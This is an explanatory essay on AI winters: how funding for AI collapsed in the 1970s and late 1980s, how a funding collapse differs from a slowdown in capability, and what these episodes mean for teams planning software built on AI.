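# Would an AI winter slow machine-learning progress, and how should software be planned without knowing?

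## What an AI winter is, and why it is not the same as slower progress

An AI winter is a long period of greatly reduced funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates one to the mid-1970s and another to the period from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. During a winter, companies stop investing and shut down their pilot projects, and researchers write "decision support" or "optimization" in proposals instead of "AI". Historians disagree about which periods count. Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field grew steadily through the 1970s and that only the later period was an AI winter.

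An AI winter concerns what investors, governments and researchers do, while a slowdown is a fall in the rate at which AI systems gain ability, whatever its cause. A loss of funding could cause a slowdown, or a slowdown could come first and lead funders to withdraw. A winter can also happen without a slowdown, and a slowdown without a winter.

### Where the term comes from

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, during a boom built on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the meeting was starting to feel like a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel there by describing a worst case, recorded in the transcript *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Within five years,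 he supposed, the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan's government would drop its Fifth Generation computer project, every startup would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. A backlash would then cut off money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

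The panel spread the phrase "AI Winter", but McDermott mentioned that some people already used it for this condition. The phrase alluded to nuclear winter, the prospect that soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet. McDermott thought an AI winter was unlikely, even in a milder form. Haigh judges that the scenario had largely come true by the end of the decade.

In the panel transcript, the AI researcher Roger Schank worried that large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, he feared, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and government support would end. Later accounts often use "AI winter" for a different chain reaction, which the transcript does not support: pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, then to funding bodies, and serious research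 stops. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits this picture to the AI researcher Daniel Crevier and names Marvin Minsky and Schank as the people who warned of the coming bust. But Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

Other speakers doubted even that. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting, and thought this might even be good for research. People have therefore disagreed about how a loss of enthusiasm affects funding, and how a loss of funding affects science, since the term was first used in public.

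### Money, research activity and ability

In everyday use, "winter" covers several things at once. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three of them: "Funding will dry up, research will sputter, and progress will stall." Funding, research and progress are different quantities, and each needs its own measure.

Money includes research grants, investment in startups, and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips). Research activity is the number of people working on AI and what they produce. Papers and conference attendance are rough indicators of it. Ability is how well AI systems perform when tested.

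AI research activity grew in the 1970s even as big American laboratories faced stricter terms for military funding. Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Haigh's figures in Communications of the ACM. Most of the field had never depended on those large contracts. Research activity is also a poor measure of what models can do. Senator counted the papers at one leading conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title and found 2 in 2023 and 264 in 2025. These counts show where researchers turned their attention, but they would be much the same if the models had hardly improved.

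### Why a winter needs a number

Without a threshold for an AI winter, people can look at the same market and disagree about whether one has begun. Fortune (2025) reported in October that technology executives disagreed over whether AI was cooling. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called the moment "early spring", a description that no later event could show to be wrong.

*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) defines a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, which can be checked against investment data. Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. From that level, a winter would mean annual investment of about $126 billion or less.

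A 50% fall is a demanding threshold by the standard of other industries. By Grunewald's figures, solar energy investment fell 24% from 2011 to 2013, and venture and private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell 48% from 2018 to 2019, so neither would count. Corporate investment in AI itself seems to have dropped by 49% from 2014 to 2015, one percentage point short of the threshold. Yet hardly anyone remembers 2015 as a winter, and it came three years after a breakthrough in computer vision had set off the present era of AI.

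A reader of the post, under the username titotal, raised a related objection. The collapse of internet companies after 2000 would probably meet the same test, yet internet use kept growing, and "internet winter" would be an odd name for the years that followed. Grunewald accepted that the definition is permissive and that investment could halve without a true AI winter. The definition doesn't include duration or public interest, so a single bad year satisfies it. It works best as a minimum condition, with a winter also requiring the fall in investment to last.

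### How machine learning works, and how to measure its progress

Expert systems followed rules that people wrote, whereas in machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, a program learns its behaviour from examples. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an early example, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s. The machine had a 400-pixel camera, eight outputs and 512 adjustable weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one signal influences another. When shown sample images, it strengthened some weights and weakened others so that its outputs fitted the samples better.

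This adjustment is called training. The Perceptron had a single layer of weights, which limited the patterns it could recognise. Networks with several layers avoid this limit but are harder to train, because an error in the output could come from any of many weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to trace the error backwards through the layers and correct each weight accordingly. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks of this general kind with billions of weights or more. Much of their training consists of repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly.

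Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI models. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the quantity of data. Money affects what models can do most directly through compute, because developers have to buy or rent the chips that supply it.

The other main source of improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a better model with the same compute or an equally good model with less. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a training run that costs $80 million today will cost $10 million in three years, even if chip prices don't change. Grunewald cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, for image recognition, the halving took somewhere between 4 and 25 months. The width of that range matters for any forecast because a fall in chip purchases would not directly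 stop algorithmic progress.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, to measure whether systems are improving. In speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a best rate of 13.5% on news broadcasts, down from 16.2% the year before. That is an improvement of about a sixth in one year, provided the two years' recordings were equally hard. Once the best systems make almost no errors on a benchmark, scores can barely improve, so a flat score is then weak evidence that the technology has stopped advancing.

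The time horizon avoids part of that problem. It is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same agent's horizon at 80% is shorter because the required success rate is higher.

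We can also use the time horizon to define a slowdown exactly. If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*), and a slowdown is an increase in *d*. An agent with a one-hour horizon would reach sixteen hours in two years if the horizon doubled every six months, but only four hours if it doubled every twelve. The horizon still quadruples in the slower case, so a slowdown is very different from progress stopping.

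### The four combinations

With money and ability measured separately, there are four possible states of affairs.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | Speech recognition in the 1990s | Machine translation after 1966 |
| **No winter** | Large language models since 2022 | AI research in 1984, by Schank's account |

Machine translation fits the popular idea of a winter in that progress was slow after it lost funding, but poor progress had already helped to cause that loss. People already doubted that machine translation was feasible when a US scientific committee investigated it. The committee published a damning report in 1966, and American funding dried up. IBM achieved striking results with statistical methods only in the late 1980s.

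Speech recognition improved during an AI winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and grants became harder to get. In the same years, Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, dictation software moved from IBM mainframes to ordinary personal computers. But IBM did not regard its speech group as doing AI, and the US military research agency DARPA was still sponsoring workshops on speech in 1998. Speech recognition evidently kept its sponsors through the winter, so its progress is little evidence of how a branch of AI fares when it loses its own funding.

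A slowdown in the middle of a boom is harder to notice. At the 1984 panel, Schank recounted a conversation with an official of ARPA (now DARPA) who had more research money than there were scientists to spend it on. Companies were drawing people into product development, and Schank saw fewer and fewer of them working on the hard problems. This is one researcher's impression, unsupported by measurement. But the same combination is a real possibility today. Titotal calls it "AI autumn", a period of steady investment and wide use with far fewer advances, and gives self-driving cars as an example. Grunewald notes that self-driving car companies took in more than $12 billion in 2021, above their average for the preceding decade, although the cars had clearly failed to arrive on schedule.

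Since 2022, both spending on large language models and the models' abilities have risen. Of the four cases, this is the least informative about what a winter would do, because it cannot show how much of the progress depended on the spending.

### Why software teams have a stake in the difference

When a team builds software on AI models, its plans for tools, costs and suppliers depend on different things. The ability of future models determines which features will become possible and how much of today's scaffolding, the code that makes up for what a model cannot yet do, will be wasted work. Investment determines whether a supplier can keep selling below cost, or stay in business. Research activity affects how easily the team can hire people who know the field, and whether anyone outside the supplier is still improving the methods it uses.

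A company can therefore be right that a technology will last and still have to replace the tools it bought. In the 1980s, a company that wanted to build an expert system could buy tools from Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group or IntelliCorp. Senator reports that none of these suppliers exists today, but that the rule-processing technique they sold became an ordinary feature of Oracle and other database systems.

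## How funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s

Several funders cut their support for AI between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s: the US agencies that paid for machine translation, the US military research agency ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), and Britain's Science Research Council. Their reasons differed, and some had little to do with how well AI worked. In the second collapse, which began in 1987, both companies and governments withdrew funding.

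### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer translating 49 Russian sentences into English. They had picked the sentences beforehand, and the machine had a vocabulary of 250 words. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation then paid for about a decade of research. The goal was a program that could translate Russian technical text into English as readable as an American scientist's writing.

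In 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose findings are in *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee decided that most of this research had a practical purpose, so it compared the machines with the human translators the government could already hire.

Machine translation performed poorly. In one reading test on physics documents, people given raw machine output read 21% more slowly than those given a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Editors could correct the output, but then it was no longer cheap. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for work by outside contractors. A government translation bureau charged $16, though its rate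 was per 1,000 English words. There was no shortage of translators either, since the bureau had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years, more than it spent on all translation in one year. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is closer, because much of the military money probably went on computer equipment.

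Hutchins also criticises the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that could handle only its own prepared sentences. He faults it for considering only the US government's needs and ignoring commercial demand. But he agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

Substantial American funding then stopped for some twenty years, though some projects had ended before the report and others outlasted it. By Hutchins's account, government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. The committee wanted the government to keep paying for basic research on language and computers, and its chairman suggested $2.5–3 million a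 year. He wrote that recommendation because other scientists feared that sponsors would stop funding the whole subject after reading the report.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the speech contract

During the 1960s ARPA gave a few AI laboratories millions of dollars and left them largely free to choose their research. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in funding people rather than projects. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 ended that arrangement by limiting the Department of Defense to funding research with a direct military purpose.

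The amendment applied to military research in general, and nothing AI researchers had done prompted it. But ARPA was the field's main funder, and the laboratories that depended on it now had to show that their work would soon produce something the military could use. By 1974 funding for open-ended AI projects was hard to find. This part of the first collapse therefore resulted from a change in the funder's rules, not from a technical test of AI.

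DARPA's decision to cut speech recognition funding looks more like a response to a broken promise. In 1971 the agency started a five-year programme to develop systems that could understand spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary. According to Daniel Crevier's history of AI, DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's voice. The team at Carnegie Mellon University produced one that understood English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order. DARPA felt cheated and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

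Other accounts partly conflict with this one. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems at the end of the programme in 1976, and one, Harpy, came closer to the original goals than any rival. If both accounts are broadly right, the researchers nearly delivered what the programme had specified but still disappointed a sponsor who had expected something more useful.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec told Crevier that such expectations grew from one proposal to the next. Researchers who had delivered less than they promised DARPA felt they could not promise less the next time, so they promised more. This can widen the gap between promise and result even while the research is going well.

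### Lighthill's verdict and the replies

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain. In 1972 its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on research by the historian Jon Agar, the Council was worried about costs and indicated quite strongly to him what it expected. The Council published his survey with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

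Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. He saw respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped for, in practical automation and in computer models of the brain and mind. He was much harsher about "building robots", his name for work on general abilities such as common-sense problem solving and hand-eye coordination. This work was supposed to connect the other two kinds, and because he thought it was failing, he doubted that AI was a single subject.

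He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. A program looking for a proof or a plan has several options at each step. With *b* options at every step, there are *b*^*d* sequences of *d* steps. If *b* is 10, there are a million sequences of six steps and a billion of nine, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. A program might therefore solve a toy problem, such as stacking coloured blocks on a simulated table, but fail on a realistic one, and better hardware would not help much.

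Lighthill thought programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the particular problem. The best chess programs played like an experienced club amateur, and he gave most of the credit to the people who wrote the programs' rules for judging a position. Yet respected scientists wrote to him in 1972 that a machine with general, human-level intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

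Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy of Stanford University made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that AI researchers studied how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was an animal or a machine, and that Lighthill's categories had no place for this work.

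McCarthy also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" was by definition a device for reducing it. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system that used conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that the system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position above a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

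McCarthy's reply deals well with the charge that AI had no aims of its own. It is weaker on performance, because researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion but had not overcome it. McCarthy conceded that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published incorrect predictions, and that many papers announced what a program could do without explaining how it did it. He called AI research "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill disagreed more about whether the work deserved more time than about what the programs could do in 1973. Both underrated search in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely by examining far more positions than earlier machines could.

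Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he forecast that robot-building would lose prestige and then funding, and his readers had the power to bring this about. The British academic establishment, including the Council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. At the University of Edinburgh, one of the country's two main centres, the AI department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams (2024). Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey programme.

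### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

By then researchers had changed what they were promising. Many had accepted that a program needs detailed knowledge of its subject, much as Lighthill had observed, and they now presented programs built on such knowledge as a product. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the judgement of a skilled professional. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, write rules from the answers and run them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it to the faulty rules and asked the specialist how to correct them.

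The best-known example was the expert system XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, though some sources give $40 million over six years. According to Senator, estimates of total investment in expert systems in 1985 are usually about $1 billion. Large firms spent much of it on in-house AI departments.

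Governments joined in largely because other governments had. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Britain started the Alvey programme, and European governments launched a joint programme called ESPRIT. Fear of falling behind could secure funding before anyone had tested the technology at full scale, but it also meant that if Japan failed, the other programmes would lose one of their main justifications.

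The Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA won support in Congress by promising military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Haigh, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, writes that it rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computer hardware improved. Ten years earlier, Lighthill had argued that hardware was not holding such methods back.

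### Why the market for Lisp machines disappeared

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold similar machines. The machines also came with programming tools that were hard to find elsewhere.

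This market collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost its customers in roughly a year. According to Senator, the makers of specialised machines could not keep up with Sun, Apollo and other firms, which were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger group of customers. Companies such as Lucid and Franz offered versions of Lisp for the general-purpose computers, and published tests soon showed that it ran faster on them than on the specialised machines. Customers could keep their programs and buy a cheaper machine.

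Lisp still worked, and AI programs had become cheaper to run. The Lisp-machine makers suffered because they charged a high price for an advantage their machines no longer had. This matters for any definition of a winter based only on spending. If the price of compute halved and developers bought the same amount as before, spending would halve too, but nobody would have less compute.

A more serious problem with expert systems was upkeep. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially when a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. The programs could not learn, so people had to update them by hand whenever a company's products or procedures changed. The programs also became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered, and they often addressed too small a part of the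 job. Senator points out that automating diagnosis did little for doctors, because diagnosis is only a small part of their work.

So expert systems could do what their best demonstrations had shown, but most buyers could not justify the cost. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a disputed idea, and startups with close ties to universities sold them in the same years. But companies found they could use the databases, and the suppliers thrived. Inflated expectations and a rush of startups therefore cannot alone explain why the expert-system market failed.

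Company spending on AI seems to have fallen more slowly than the Lisp-machine market. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American AI industry. One headline is thin evidence, but it suggests the industry was still growing slightly three years after the Lisp-machine market collapsed.

### DARPA changes direction

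DARPA's second withdrawal from AI began in 1987, the year the Lisp-machine market collapsed. Jack Schwartz took over the agency's computing office that year and cut AI funding heavily. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and wanted DARPA to fund whichever technology was about to take off, and he did not think that was AI. At the end of 1987, the agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle. Wider government budget cuts added to the pressure.

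Roland and Shiman, as quoted in Communications of the ACM, write that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The leaders moved computer research towards high-performance computing, which uses very fast machines for numerical problems. Strategic Computing ended partly because it had disappointed and partly because DARPA wanted the money for this other research, although the programme's speech recognition work had gone well. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

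One product of the programme proved very valuable only after the cuts. In 1991 the US military introduced a planning tool called DART and used it to organise transport and supplies for the Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had by 1995 saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. This shows that a funder who judges a research programme after four or five years may miss most of its return, although one success in logistics cannot show that the cancelled projects would have been as valuable.

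### How the two collapses compare

| | Who paid | What went wrong | How long large-scale money stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US machine translation** | Three federal agencies | Poor quality and no cost advantage over people | About twenty years |
| **US AI laboratories, 1970s** | Mainly ARPA | New rules for military research, missed promises | About a decade |
| **British AI** | Mainly one research council | Loss of confidence in the field's aims and methods | About a decade |
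| **Lisp machines** | Companies and research laboratories | Cheaper general-purpose computers | It did not return |
| **Expert systems** | Companies and government programmes | High upkeep, narrow reliability | From under ten years to twenty, by different accounts |

In the first collapse, a few officials controlled most of the affected laboratories' funding. One committee or one change in the law could quickly do great damage, but mainly to people who depended on the funder involved. Peter Hart's career, described in Communications of the ACM, shows that researchers could find work elsewhere. When ARPA's money for his robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, he moved into expert systems, later ran an AI laboratory for the oilfield company Schlumberger, and in 1983 co-founded a startup.

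In the late 1980s, companies and governments cut back on AI at about the same time. This took longer than a cut by a single agency because many separate customers had to lose interest, but it left fewer alternative sources of money. In South Korea, however, AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The length of the second winter depends on what one counts. Senator, as noted earlier, dates its end to the mid-1990s. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, based partly on how often books mentioned artificial intelligence, which was still falling in 2010. That frequency measures the popularity of a term researchers were avoiding, so funding for the same kinds of work may have recovered sooner under other names.

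### What today's boom shares with the 1980s

AI today shares several features with the expert-system years. One technique, the large language model, dominates both research and investment, so a serious flaw in it would affect most of the field at once. The work again depends on specialised chips. Many customers are also getting smaller returns than they were promised. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. However, a failed pilot is weak evidence about the technology, since companies use pilots to find out what isn't worth buying.

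Today's AI chips resemble Lisp machines only in part. Small companies made Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories, and general-purpose computers with a much larger market displaced them. Some of the richest companies in the world now supply AI chips and install them in the same data centres as other computing. The chips already sell in such quantities that a general-purpose rival with a much larger market is harder to imagine.

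AI is also used far more widely now than in the 1980s. Senator reports that 78% of organisations use it for at least one function, whereas publicity for expert systems focused on the same few successes, above all XCON. Suppliers in the 1980s sold to a small number of corporate and research buyers, while today's also sell to the general public. After inflation, corporate AI investment in 2024 was more than 80 times the 1985 estimate for expert systems, although the two figures do not cover quite the same things.

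Wide use makes it less likely that customers will abandon AI altogether, as many did with expert systems. It gives less protection against a fall in investment, because investors who paid for much faster growth can be disappointed even by a product that sells well. Forecasts in August 2025 put large technology companies' investment that year at about $364 billion. A handful of boards therefore have the kind of influence over AI's budget that a few government agencies had when ARPA was funding research, and in this respect the present boom is closer to the 1960s than to the 1980s.

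## What happened to research and to system performance during the winters

AI research grew during the funding cuts of the 1970s and shrank after the cuts of the late 1980s. In the few fields with long records of performance, systems improved through both periods. But those records are sparse, and most of them come from work that kept its funding.

### More AI researchers in the 1970s

Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, disputes the usual account, repeated in *A brief history of AI* (2021), that the American and British cuts slowed AI and began a winter that lasted until the 1980s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, and almost tripled in the next five years, to 3,500. The group therefore grew by roughly a fifth each year both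 before and after the report.

The growth of computing in general does not explain this. ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977.

Haigh suggests that people remember the decade differently because the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and people from those laboratories gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs. At the 1977 conference, the field's founders, their students and their students' students gave at least six of the nine invited papers.

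Membership is a loose measure of research, since a person can join a society without doing any. It also doesn't measure results, and Haigh himself describes progress in these years as slow. Researchers were learning that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or worse, which means that no known method solves every case without the amount of work exploding as the problem grows. *A brief history of AI* lists a failure to recognise this difficulty among the causes of the halt. So if AI systems improved slowly in the 1970s, the reason may not have been a lack of money.

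### Fewer people at AI conferences after 1986

AI research declined after 1986 by several measures. Attendance at AI conferences reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the shortage of grants left fewer places for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, was not given for AI work between 1995 and 2010.

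Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. ACM's 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. The damage probably fell on people who had not yet started their careers, and losing such people affects a field years later.

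Attendance figures may also exaggerate the decline, because some researchers who stopped going to general AI conferences may have moved to specialised ones. In the 1980s most AI researchers went to two general conferences, but by the early 2010s they had spread across about a dozen specialised ones. Researchers interested in learning had held their own workshops since 1981, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and a separate conference for neural networks started in 1987.

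### What researchers found while money was short

Haigh thinks AI became more varied during the winter because people lost faith in the dominant methods and had room to try others. Several methods that gained ground then led directly to current systems. One was back-propagation, a technique for training networks with several layers that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in 1986.

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the Bayesian network from the mid-1980s. Earlier AI programs mostly treated statements as true or false, and expert systems that included degrees of confidence calculated them with arbitrary rules. Pearl used probability theory instead. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a symptom appears in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, 9 will have both the disease and the symptom, and 99 will have only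 the symptom. A patient with the symptom therefore has a 9 in 108, or about 8%, chance of having the disease. A Bayesian network makes this kind of calculation across many connected causes and observations, and updates its estimates as new observations arrive. Pearl's book on the subject appeared in 1988. By 1995, the textbook that became standard for undergraduates gave special attention to probabilistic methods.

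IBM's speech group, under Fred Jelinek, stopped trying to write down the rules of language and instead trained a statistical model to guess the intended word from how likely one word is to follow another in English text. This required an enormous amount of text, and much of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. IBM then applied the same approach to translation. By about 1992 statistical methods had also replaced handwritten rules in most research on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

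At Bell Labs, researchers including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio trained neural networks to read handwritten digits. The work began in the mid-1980s with examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. In 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines.

Much of this work started before funding fell. IBM began its speech research in the 1970s, and the other three projects were under way by 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. These projects are good evidence that promising research can survive a winter, but weaker evidence that researchers can start something equally promising during one.

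### Other names and other budgets

Most funders of these projects did not think of them as AI. IBM wanted new uses for its mainframes because smaller computers were taking its customers. The Postal Service wanted to sort mail. Rumelhart worked in psychology. Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Canada then became a centre for neural-network research. Even rule-based programs stayed in use at companies during the 1990s, under the name "business logic".

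Neural-network researchers also avoided the AI label because leading AI researchers had defined the field around symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. They called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" instead. As late as 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested.

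The winter is hard to use as a test of whether AI can advance without funding, because the answer depends on whether speech recognition and digit reading count as AI. If they do, AI funding fell by less than commonly thought. Otherwise, their progress isn't evidence about AI. Either way, they show that a field can keep advancing when its name becomes unpopular, provided somebody still wants the product.

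### A formula in which the winters leave no mark

A statistical model gives a more general argument that the winters did little harm. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply a formula that economists use to describe how an industry turns equipment and labour into products:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is a measure of AI output, such as the number of papers published in a year. *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people working in computer science occupations, and *A* is productivity, which covers everything else. The exponents mean that 1% more computing power raises output by about 0.2%, and 1% more people raises it by about 0.8%.

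Douglas and Verstyuk took these exponents from 2017 statistics on American research and development firms, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value the firms add, rather than fitting them to the history of AI. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, and 32^0.2 is 2, so this growth would double AI output every ten years. AI papers and patents have doubled about that often.

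Douglas and Verstyuk adjusted only the average level of *A* for each measure. The formula then accounts for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 79% in the ratings of chess programs. In a footnote, they say the periods people call AI winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, "do not seem like outliers". If that is right, research stayed on its long-run path while funding collapsed.

The data can barely test this remark because before 2000 they come only once a decade. The figures for labour run from 1970 to 2022, so annual data from 2000 onwards would supply 23 of the 26 observations for papers and leave three for the previous thirty years. If output had slumped in 1975 and recovered by 1980, the data would not show it.

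The two inputs would also have barely changed, even if funders had stopped paying for AI entirely. *K* covers all the computers that American businesses owned, and Douglas and Verstyuk assume that a constant share of them went to AI. *L* counts everyone employed as a computer scientist or systems analyst. A winter could therefore appear only as a gap between predicted and actual output, and there are too few observations to detect a short gap.

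Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt that the share was constant in recent years. They point to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, whose revenue rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. If the share can rise that much in a boom, it could also have fallen in a winter.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimates that AI researchers worked on $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as quickly as their budgets shrank, so a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) in both 1960 and 1990. Researchers had many more machines by 1990, so AI's total computing power grew, and its share of all computing power may even have held steady. But the computing power available to each researcher's program barely changed over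 decades in which Douglas and Verstyuk's *K* grew enormously.

The high percentages are also weaker evidence for the formula than they look, because papers, patents and computing power all rose over the period, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily will fit each other well. Still, Douglas and Verstyuk found that papers and patents were mostly above the formula's predictions in the earlier decades, whereas a lasting loss of output would have put them below. The data therefore count against a long, deep fall in the number of papers and patents, but they don't show whether AI systems improved more slowly than they otherwise would have.

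### Records of what the systems could do

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles performance measurements for game playing, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Across these fields, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better hardware did. Most improvement came in small steps.

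Chess has the longest performance record. The best programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and progress was smooth from the 1960s until about 2008, including during both winters. A player rated 50 Elo points above an opponent can expect to take about 57% of the points in a match. At this rate of progress, a program would take about 95% of the points against one from ten years earlier.

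But Moravec names chess as the main exception to the shortage of computing power, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. Smooth progress in chess therefore shows only what happened in a part of AI that kept its resources. The same objection applies to the chess ratings that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

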